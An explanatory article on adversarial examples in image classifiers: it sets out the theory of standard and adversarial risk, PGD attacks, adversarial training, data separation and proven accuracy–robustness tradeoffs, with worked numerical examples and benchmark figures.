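# Non-robust features, and how accurate but fragile classifiers and robust classifiers can fit the same data

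## What do accuracy and robustness mean for a classifier?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, and they make few mistakes on ordinary photographs. But an attacker can usually make a network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. A robust classifier keeps giving the right label despite such changes.

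Accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Two classifiers may both label the same photographs correctly, even though tiny changes to the photographs cause only one of them to make errors. Researchers want to know when both kinds of classifier exist, which kind training tends to find, and what the fragile kind has learned. A prominent answer to the last question is that it relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the photograph can flip.

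### Error on ordinary data

The theory starts from a data distribution D, which is a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. The support of D is the set of inputs that can occur (strictly, the inputs around which every ball, however small, has positive probability). For photographs, the support is a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, nearly all of which look like television static.

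The standard error of a classifier f is the chance that it mislabels a fresh draw from D:

$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f(x) \neq y\right]$$

Standard accuracy is one minus this error. Nobody can write down D for photographs, so researchers estimate the error from test images that they kept out of training. Much of the work on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and horses.

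The standard error of a classifier f depends only on its outputs on the support of the data distribution. Two classifiers that agree there have the same standard error, but they may still disagree on a slightly altered photograph, which can fall just outside the support.

A neural network has adjustable parameters, θ, and a loss L(θ, x, y) that is low when the network assigns a high probability to the correct label y for an input x. Standard training computes the gradient of the average loss, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

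### How small is a small change?

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. The ℓ∞ norm of a change to the image is the size of the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the norm the researchers choose.

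The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A red value of 120 may therefore change to anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values may change at once, but even if each changes by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is only about 1.74. Two images of random noise typically lie about 22.6 apart.

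With the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can shift every value by about two levels out of 255, or shift a single value by 127 levels and leave the rest unchanged. Both norms are rough approximations of what people can see.

### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They expected a good image classifier to keep the same label when a photograph changes very slightly, since such a change cannot turn one kind of object into another. To test this, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change, in ℓ2 norm, that would make the network assign it. They found one for every image they tried. In one set of photographs, they changed the pixel values by an average of less than two levels out of 255, and AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich".

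Random noise has a much weaker effect. When noise made handwritten digits hard for people to read, about half were still classified correctly, while far smaller changes chosen by the search brought accuracy to zero. The other surprise was that some of the altered images transferred, meaning they also fooled networks of a different size or networks trained on entirely separate images. Examples built against one small digit network fooled another on 20.3% of attempts, while larger random noise never fooled it. This would not be expected if the errors were an accident of one training run.

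Battista Biggio and colleagues, who came from computer security, independently found the same weakness. Spam-filter researchers had studied this kind of evasion for years before either group.

### Attacking with projected gradient descent

The standard attack today is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both testing and defence. Training holds the images fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss. PGD holds the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it:

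$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss. Using only the sign of the gradient, it moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. The attack repeats these steps, starting with a new gradient.

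Suppose a colour value starts at 120 and the budget is 8. The random start puts it at 125. If raising it increases the classifier's loss, a step of 2 takes it to 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128.

PGD can miss the worst perturbation within the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks there and the attack climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around individual test images and found that the peaks had very similar heights, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. PGD with 20 steps reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. AutoAttack, a later and stronger set of four attacks, reduces accuracy to 44.04% for the version listed on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust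 classifiers.

### Adversarial training

If an attacker can find the worst change to an image, a defender can train on it. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that makes the loss on each image as large as possible. The outer part is training, which finds parameters that make this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each batch of training images, then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images with their original labels. The defender then attacks the next batch using the updated network.

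Training against a weak attack doesn't make a network robust to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single large gradient step in place of PGD, their networks resisted that attack but remained defenceless against PGD. Training with seven steps of PGD worked, but the network classified only 87.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with standard training. It also takes far more computing, because every attack step needs its own pass through the network.

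Even successful adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training minimises a loss that may be lower than the true worst-case loss.

### Adversarial risk and its two readings

Training works with the loss because it has useful gradients. The quantity of real interest is the adversarial risk, the chance that some allowed change makes the classifier wrong:

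$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\exists\,\delta,\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon:\ f(x+\delta)\neq y\right]$$

Robust accuracy is one minus adversarial risk. With a perturbation budget of zero, adversarial risk equals standard error, and it never decreases as the budget grows. A classifier must be both stable and correct to have high robust accuracy. One that labels every image "cat" never changes its output under attack, but its adversarial risk on CIFAR-10 is 90%.

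No one can try every change within the budget, so measured robust accuracy is the share of test images on which a chosen set of attacks failed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that this share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on more images. For some networks, it is also possible to prove that no change within the budget alters the output for a given image. The share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound.

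The formula hides a choice about what "wrong" means. It compares the output on the altered input with the label of the original. One could instead ask for the correct label of the altered input itself. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, set the two side by side, writing c for the true labelling function:

- Constant in the ball: the classifier fails at x if some z within the budget has f(z) ≠ c(x). It must give the original label throughout the ball around x.
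- Exact in the ball: the classifier fails at x if some z within the budget has f(z) ≠ c(z). It must agree with the truth at every point of the ball.

A toy case shows how accuracy and robustness conflict. The input is a temperature, and the true label is "warm" above 0 degrees and "cold" otherwise. Half the data are at 1 degree and half are at −10 degrees, and the attacker may shift a reading by up to 2 degrees. One classifier uses the true cut-off of 0, and another uses −5. Both have zero standard error.

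The classifier with the true cut-off has zero risk on the exact reading, since it agrees with the truth everywhere. Its risk on the constant reading is one half, because the attacker can change 1 degree to −1, where the classifier outputs "cold". The classifier with the cut-off at −5 outputs "warm" everywhere from −1 to 3 degrees, so its risk on the constant reading is zero. But "warm" is wrong at −1, so its risk on the exact reading is one half.

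Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a chosen group of them contains an odd or even number of ones, so flipping any bit in the group changes the true label. On the constant reading, the true function itself therefore has an adversarial risk of 100% when the adversary can flip one bit.

They prefer the exact reading because an attack should count only where it makes the classifier's prediction differ from the true label. But the exact reading requires the true label of every altered image, and nobody has those labels. The constant reading requires only the original image's label, so nearly all work on images uses it. Below, "adversarial risk" refers to the constant reading unless stated otherwise.

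The choice already matters at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, even though such a small budget should not change a photograph's true label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label, which would put human robust accuracy at around 90%. To score 100%, a classifier would have to give even these images their original labels, for example answering "horse" where people no longer see one.

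### What a network learns to represent

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list from the last layer before the output layer is the network's representation of the image, φ(x). The output layer computes a score for each class by taking a weighted sum of the entries in φ(x) and adding a constant, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Because this last step is so simple, most of the processing that distinguishes cats from trucks happens in the earlier layers.

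In older vision systems, engineers designed such numbers by hand, for instance as a histogram of colours. A network learns its representation during training, which sets the parameters that produce it. In this literature, a "feature" is any function from images to numbers, so each entry in the representation is a feature, and so is any weighted sum of entries. Szegedy and colleagues found no reason to favour single entries, because images with a high value for a random combination of entries resembled one another about as much as images with a high value for just one.

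A representation can also be used for a task other than the one that produced it. Szegedy and colleagues took a network trained on about ten million unlabeled YouTube images and, without changing it, trained a simple car detector on its last layer. Tiny changes to pictures of cars fooled this detector too. Since its output depends on the image only through φ(x), any adversarial example must change the representation, and a small change in pixels can evidently change it a lot.

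### The best robust accuracy so far

As of late 2026, the best established robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, for perturbations of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Bartoldson and colleagues reached it in 2024 with their largest network, which they trained adversarially on 300 million synthetic images. Its standard accuracy is 93.68%. The RobustBench table that lists this result also includes a network with standard training, which has an accuracy of 94.78% on unmodified images and 0.0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is only 42.66%.

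*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best standard accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10, about six points above the average for the ten most robust networks. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is unavoidable for a robust network.

Some reported robust accuracies are higher, but they need careful interpretation. A modified version of the record network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. Two papers from autumn 2026 report more than 76% for classifiers that use fresh random numbers each time they label an image. RobustBench does not accept such classifiers, because randomness can make the attacker's gradients unreliable without making the classifier more robust.

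Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, measured 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. But accuracy was only 70.59% on images made by running PGD on an unrelated network, so AutoAttack had missed some changes that fool the classifier. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, reached 76.11% under attack by adding noise to the input of an adversarially trained network and fitting small extra modules to handle the noise. With the noise switched off, the adapted network's accuracy under attack was 37.38%, lower than the original network's 46.99%. The gain therefore depends on the noise, and a stronger attack on the noisy version may shrink it.

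## Can the same data support a perfect fragile classifier and a perfect robust one?

Yes, and a dataset with two numbers per input is enough to show it. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let each input have the coordinates x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.01y. The only possible inputs are (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01). A classifier that outputs the sign of x₁ and one that outputs the sign of x₂ both have zero standard error.

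An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 can move x₂ from 0.01 to −0.01, or the reverse, so the classifier that uses x₂ has an adversarial risk of 1. The attacker can only lower x₁ from 1 to 0.98, so the classifier that uses x₁ has an adversarial risk of zero.

A classifier can also combine the coordinates, for instance by taking the sign of x₁ + kx₂ for some positive weight k. On unmodified inputs the size of this sum is 1 + 0.01k, and the attacker can shift the sum by up to 0.02(1 + k). With k = 10, the size is 1.1 and the largest shift is 0.22, so the classifier is robust. With k = 100, the size is 2 and the largest shift is 2.02, so the attacker can flip every output. A weight of 100 can arise in practice, because engineers routinely rescale coordinates to have the same spread, and adding the two rescaled coordinates produces the classifier with k = 100.

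### When a perfect robust classifier exists

A classifier has zero adversarial risk if, for every input that can occur, it outputs that input's label throughout the ball of radius ε around it. This is possible whenever inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart, because then no ball from one class touches a ball from another. The classifier can output "cat" in all the cat balls, "dog" in all the dog balls, and anything elsewhere.

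The condition is also necessary, except when the distance is exactly 2ε. If a cat photograph and a dog photograph are less than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so any label a classifier gives it is wrong for one of them. Balls of the same class can overlap. But if all the balls form one connected region and the inputs have more than one label, a ball from one class must meet a ball from another. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that zero adversarial risk is then impossible.

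A similar condition applies when labels are partly random and no classifier is perfect. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, call it a margin condition: some classifier with the lowest possible standard error must keep its output constant within ε of every input. If one does, robustness costs no accuracy. They tested this on inputs spread evenly over two squares, with a gap of width 2 between them. In one square 70% of the labels were +1, and in the other 30% were, so the lowest possible error was 0.3. They fitted linear classifiers to 100,000 examples with a penalty for adversarial errors. The standard error stayed at 0.3 for every ℓ∞ budget up to 1, which is half the gap, and could rise beyond it. (Classes that overlap or nearly touch, where robustness does cost accuracy, are the subject of the next section.)

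### When a perfect fragile classifier exists

Standard error measures mistakes only on inputs that can occur, so a classifier can be wrong on other inputs without raising it. Suppose x is a cat photograph and some image z within ε of x lies outside the support of the cat class. If z can never occur as a photograph, a classifier may label it "dog" and still have zero standard error. If z is a real dog photograph, a perfect classifier has to label it "dog". In both cases, an attacker can turn x into z and get the wrong label.

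When the classes are more than 2ε apart, a point z outside the data can be within ε of inputs from only one class, so the classifier can mislabel every such point without conflict. If every input has such a point within ε, the classifier has zero standard error and an adversarial risk of 1. The two-coordinate data meet both conditions because the classes are 2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm and each is a single point surrounded by empty space.

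If data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, a perfect fragile classifier exists for every perturbation size, however small. This is because every point on the surface has points off the surface arbitrarily close to it, as every point on a sheet of paper in a room does.

Suggala and colleagues study an example in which some coordinates vary and the rest are blank, meaning always zero. The weights on the blank coordinates don't affect standard error, so many classifiers are equally accurate, but their adversarial risks can differ greatly. For example, suppose x₁ = y again and has a weight of 1, and there are 3,000 blank coordinates, each with a weight of 1/√3,000, or about 0.018. On real data the weighted sum is +1 or −1, and its sign is always right. But an attacker who shifts every blank coordinate by 0.02 can change the sum by about 1.1, enough to flip its sign.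 Setting the blank weights to zero makes the classifier robust.

Unlike the fragile coordinate x₂ in the earlier example, the blank coordinates here do not predict the label. So an accurate classifier can be fragile without having picked up a fragile pattern in the data.

Photographs do seem to be thin in this sense. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) fitted a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. The cube of all possible pixel values has a volume of 1. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, their average figure corresponds to a box with a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, and at 96 by 96 pixels to about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰. These numbers are rough because each class had only 300 photographs, and the researchers added flipped,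 rotated and cropped copies until there were more images than pixel values in each image. Without the copies, the box would have been flat, with a volume of zero.

A robust classifier needs thinness too. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal et al., 2023) proves that robustness is possible only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This condition is not sufficient, since two thin classes can still lie very close together.

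### Two perfect classifiers for images of lines

The two-coordinate data are artificial because one coordinate is the label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gave an example that looks more like vision. The inputs are square images with d pixels, and each contains one line, which is vertical in class +1 and horizontal in class −1. Line pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, except that every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in class +1 and darker by a in class −1. A classifier can therefore use either the direction of the line or the overall brightness, though people notice only the direction.

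The linear classifier uses brightness. It adds up all the pixels and takes the sign of

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_i x_i - 1$$

Every image has √d line pixels, so the line contributes 1 to the first term, and subtracting 1 cancels it. This leaves √d·a for a vertical image and −√d·a for a horizontal one, so the standard error is zero for any positive a.

Fawzi and colleagues measure robustness as the ℓ2 length of the smallest change that flips the output, averaged over the inputs. For the linear classifier this is √d·a. With 2 by 2 images and a = 0.05, it is 0.1, and an attacker flips the output by darkening or brightening every pixel by 0.05. No perfect linear classifier is more robust by this measure, because the average distance from the inputs to a linear boundary that separates two equally common classes is at most half the distance between the class averages, and here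 the averages differ only in brightness.

The quadratic classifier uses direction. For 2 by 2 images, number the pixels down the left column and then down the right. The classifier takes the sign of

$$f_{\text{quad}}(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_4 = (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$$

Each bracket is the difference between two diagonally opposite pixels, so adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change it. For a vertical line on the left, both brackets equal 1, so the product is 1. For a horizontal line at the top, the brackets equal 1 and −1, so the product is −1. The other two images work the same way, so the standard error is again zero.

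To flip the output, an attacker has to bring one bracket to zero. The smallest change that does this lowers one pixel by a half and raises the diagonally opposite one by a half, giving an image halfway between a vertical line and a horizontal one. Its ℓ2 length is 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the value of a. No classifier could be much more robust than this. With a = 0.05, images of different classes are about 1.43 apart, so for any classifier, some change of about 0.714 is enough to cause an error.

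The contrast also holds for larger images. At 50 by 50 pixels, a brightness difference of only a = 0.002 still gives the linear classifier perfect accuracy and a robustness of 0.1. Random noise must be at least 15 times that size to have a real chance of flipping the classifier's output, so testing with noise would make it look much safer than it is.

A lack of flexibility explains why classifiers are fragile on the line images, but it can't explain fragility in general, although Fawzi and colleagues concluded that it does. The fragile and robust classifiers in the two-coordinate example are both linear. Deep networks are far more flexible than a quadratic formula, yet standard training leaves them fragile.

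The same paper has a small example with real data, in which Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier, to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. Four nonlinear versions classified every training image correctly and misclassified between 0.5% and 1.1% of test images. But the average change needed to flip their outputs varied by a factor of two, from 0.16 to 0.32 on images scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1.

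### A robust classifier for any separated data

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, turned the separation condition into an explicit classifier. They call data r-separated if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Write 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ for the set of all inputs of class i, and let the distance from x to this set be the distance to its nearest member. For each class, define

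$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\left(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\right)$$

The classifier outputs the class with the smallest value, which is the class nearest to x.

The proof depends on how fast these functions can change. If x moves to x′, its distance to any set changes by at most the distance between x and x′. This is the triangle inequality. Dividing by r gives

$$|f_i(x) - f_i(x')| \le \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, x')}{r}$$

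A function with this property has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, meaning its value changes by at most 1/r for each unit the input moves.

Now take an input x with label y. It belongs to its own class, so f_y(x) = 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so f_j(x) ≥ 2 for any other class j. An attacker who moves x by at most r can change each value by at most 1. Hence

$$f_j(x') \ge f_j(x) - 1 \ge 1 \ge f_y(x')$$

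The correct class still has the smallest value. A tie is possible only if the attacker moves the input by the full distance r and the classes are exactly 2r apart. So the classifier has zero standard error, and its adversarial risk is zero at every budget below r. In the two-coordinate example r is 1, so this classifier withstands changes almost 50 times as large as the budget of 0.02.

The theorem's classifier is unusable in practice because computing these distances requires every image of each class that could ever occur. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, is similar but measures distance only to a finite sample. The two coincide only as the sample grows without limit. Separation also does not guarantee that a simple robust classifier exists. For example, the line images are well separated, but no linear classifier can use that separation.

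### How far apart are real images?

In 2018 Suggala and colleagues left open whether the standard image datasets meet the margin condition at the budgets researchers use. Yang and colleagues measured this for four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and a subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet. They computed the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class, and did the same from each test image to the training set. The smallest distances they found have to exceed 2ε:

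| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Required distance 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets meet the separation requirement. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differs by about 54 levels out of 255 in at least one colour value, while a budget of 8/255 requires a difference of more than 16. SVHN has the narrowest margin, with a separation about one and a half times the required distance.

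These figures leave out a few bad images. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues removed three of 73,257 training images, including a picture that appeared twice, once labelled "1" and once "5". In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appeared both as a cat and as a dog, and two others were very noisy. No classifier can be right about both copies of a picture when their labels differ, but such cases are too rare to matter much.

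The result is less impressive in light of a control experiment in the appendix, where Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured again. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images with different labels fell to 0.125 within the training set and was 0.098 between test and training images, both still above the required 0.062. MNIST also passes, with 0.231 against a required 0.2, but SVHN fails, with 0.012.

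Yang and colleagues point out that real classes are further apart than random groups, which is true of these minimum distances. But if meaningless labels also pass the test on CIFAR-10, we learn little about cats and dogs when the real labels pass. The result mostly shows that hardly any two images in the dataset are close in the ℓ∞ norm, where a large difference in a single colour value puts two images far apart.

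### From a sample to the whole distribution

The theorem covers every input that can occur, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues say that these measurements do not establish what is true of all possible inputs. Adding more images can lower the smallest distance but cannot raise it.

The test images provide some evidence. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was within 0.062 of a training image from another class. If they are a fair sample, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images would be. But this only covers distances to the 50,000 images in the training set. Vastly more photographs could have been in that set, and some of them may be much closer to images from another class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether the true distributions of real image classes are separated.

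Pal and colleagues argue that separation is a mild assumption, because changing a picture of a dog by an ℓ2 length of 0.1 is unlikely to make it a picture of a cat. This is persuasive for clear photographs, but less so for dark or blurred ones, which people might label either way.

The condition does not have to hold perfectly. If setting aside a small share b of the inputs leaves the classes more than 2ε apart, the distance-based classifier built on the remaining inputs has an adversarial risk of at most b. Yang and colleagues argue much the same for real images, saying that close pairs from different classes may exist but are too rare to show up in the test sets. So a nearly perfect robust classifier for CIFAR-10 probably exists at the usual budget, though the measurements do not prove it.

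Suggala and colleagues cite user studies by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues which suggest that ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 can alter the label people give to a CIFAR-10 image. The measured distance of 0.212 is just over the 0.2 that this budget requires. These findings can both be right, because the user studies include altered images that would never occur as photographs, while separation concerns only images that do occur. The distance-based classifier keeps an altered image's original label even if people now see something else, which counts as correct on the constant reading of adversarial risk.

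To test whether a neural network can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained networks on data that included the test images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on the test set at a budget of 0.031. The SVHN network reached 100% and 99.90%, and the MNIST network reached 99.99% and 99.98%.

These networks show that a common design has enough capacity to be accurate and robust on those images, but not that it can be robust on new ones, because they were trained on the test images and their labels. When Yang and colleagues applied the same training method to CIFAR-10 without the test images, the network reached 83.87% standard accuracy and 41.75% accuracy under a PGD attack.

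### Existence does not make the robust classifier easy to find

Even when a perfect robust classifier exists and is simple, learning it can take far more data than learning an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies data for which some linear classifier has zero adversarial risk at budget r. With n training examples, a common algorithm that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes has an expected standard error of at most a constant times 1/n. But for every learning algorithm, there is a dataset of this kind on which its expected adversarial risk is at least a constant times d/n, where d is the number of coordinates. The factor of d arises because the learner has to locate the boundary precisely, and only examples close to the boundary help with that. If the classes are further apart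 than r requires, some algorithm's adversarial risk also falls in proportion to 1/n.

More data will not help if the training objective favours the fragile classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this in an appendix with a two-feature dataset for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Minimising a standard loss still produces a boundary that depends on the second feature, x₂, which predicts the label but is easy to flip. Adversarial training produces the robust classifier because it forces the model to ignore x₂.

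The two-coordinate data from the start of this section give a numerical example of this. If we rescale x₂ by a factor of 100, both coordinates equal the label. We then give them weights w₁ and w₂ whose squares add up to 1, so the score for the correct class is w₁ + w₂. A standard loss falls as this score rises, so it is lowest when both weights are 1/√2. In the original coordinates, this is the classifier with k = 100, which fails on every input at a budget of 0.02.

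Adversarial training looks at the score after the worst allowed change. The attacker can shift the first coordinate by 0.02, but the rescaled second coordinate by 2. For positive weights, the worst-case score is therefore

$$w_1 + w_2 - 0.02\,w_1 - 2\,w_2 = 0.98\,w_1 - w_2$$

Any positive weight on x₂ now lowers the score, and a negative weight lowers it even more. The best choice is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which is the robust classifier. The fragile and robust classifiers both label every unmodified input correctly, and dropping x₂ helps only under the adversarial loss.

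## When must robustness cost accuracy?

In the two-coordinate data, a classifier can ignore the fragile coordinate without losing accuracy, because the robust coordinate always equals the label. If the robust coordinate is sometimes wrong, only the fragile information can correct it, so a classifier that ignores it makes more mistakes on unmodified inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution in which any classifier must give up some accuracy to be robust.

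### One strong coordinate and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first coordinate, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates is drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of x₁ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak coordinate is right only 51.2% of the time, because its mean is small compared with its noise. But averaging all 10,000 weak coordinates shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03y. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

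An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from every weak coordinate. This moves each coordinate's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. Each change is small compared with the noise in its coordinate, but the changes all have the same sign, so averaging does not cancel them. The same budget can only move x₁ from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

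After the attack, the weak coordinates have exactly the distribution they would have if the label were reversed, so a better way of combining them would not help.

### The bound on robust accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) at this budget. The proof uses how often a classifier outputs one label when the weak coordinates have the distribution of the other label. Let a be the probability of this when x₁ agrees with the weak coordinates, and b the probability when x₁ disagrees with them.

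On unmodified inputs the weak coordinates have the distribution of the true label, so going against them is a mistake. Since x₁ agrees with them with probability p, the standard error is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b \le \delta$$

Under attack the weak coordinates have the distribution of the wrong label, so the classifier is right only when it goes against them. But x₁ still equals the true label with probability p, so it now disagrees with the weak coordinates with probability p. The accuracy under this attack is therefore (1 − p)a + pb. Because p is at least one half, 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p), and so

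$$(1-p)\,a + p\,b \;\le\; \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,a + p\,b \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\Big(p\,a + (1-p)\,b\Big) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it. Other classifiers can come close to the limits at higher standard accuracies. For example, a classifier that uses x₁ on a random fifth of inputs and the weak average on the rest has about 99% standard accuracy and 19% robust accuracy.

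More training data can't remove the tradeoff, because the proof applies to any classifier, however it was trained. The proof does require x₁ to be wrong some of the time. If p = 1, the bound places no limit on robustness, and a classifier that uses only x₁ has perfect accuracy and perfect robustness.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers on the pixels of handwritten 5s and 7s. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.2 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2). Standard training put weight even on pixels with a very weak link to the label, and the classifier reached 98.4% accuracy on the training images but 13.7% under attack. Adversarial training put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold, and the classifier reached 94.1% on the training images and 76.1% under attack.

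### The least possible adversarial risk for two classes

That bound covers one artificial distribution. For any two equally common classes, an exact formula gives the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved it in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

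Suppose each class has N images. Call a cat and a dog conflicting if they are within 2ε of each other, since no classifier can withstand every attack on both. Pair off as many conflicting cats and dogs as possible, using each image at most once. If this gives M pairs, an attacker can cause at least one error in each pair, so the adversarial risk is at least M/(2N).

Some classifier achieves exactly this risk. By König's theorem, some set of M images includes at least one from every conflict. If we allow errors on those M images, no conflicts remain among the others, so the classifier can output the right label throughout the ball around each of them.

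For example, suppose class A has points at 0, 10 and 20 on a number line, class B has points at −1, 1 and 30, and the budget is 1. The point at 0 conflicts with both −1 and 1, but it can be in only one pair, so M is 1. A classifier that outputs B from −2 to 2 gets only the point at 0 wrong, and its adversarial risk is 1/6.

For general distributions, the pairing becomes a problem in optimal transport, which studies the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Moving probability between two points costs 1 if they are more than 2ε apart and nothing otherwise. The lowest total cost, D_ε, is the share of one class that cannot be matched to the other within 2ε. The lowest possible adversarial risk is

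$$R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - D_\varepsilon\right)$$

The lowest possible risk ranges from zero, when no examples can be matched and D_ε is 1, to one half, when all of them can be matched and no classifier beats guessing. When the perturbation budget is zero, the formula gives the lowest possible standard classification error.

In the Tsipras distribution, shifting every weak coordinate by 2η turns one class's weak coordinates into the other's. Only x₁ then separates the classes. It is +1 for 95% of one class and 5% of the other, so 10% of each class can be matched with the other. D_ε is therefore 0.9, and the lowest adversarial risk is 5% for any budget from η up to 1, while the lowest standard error is close to zero.

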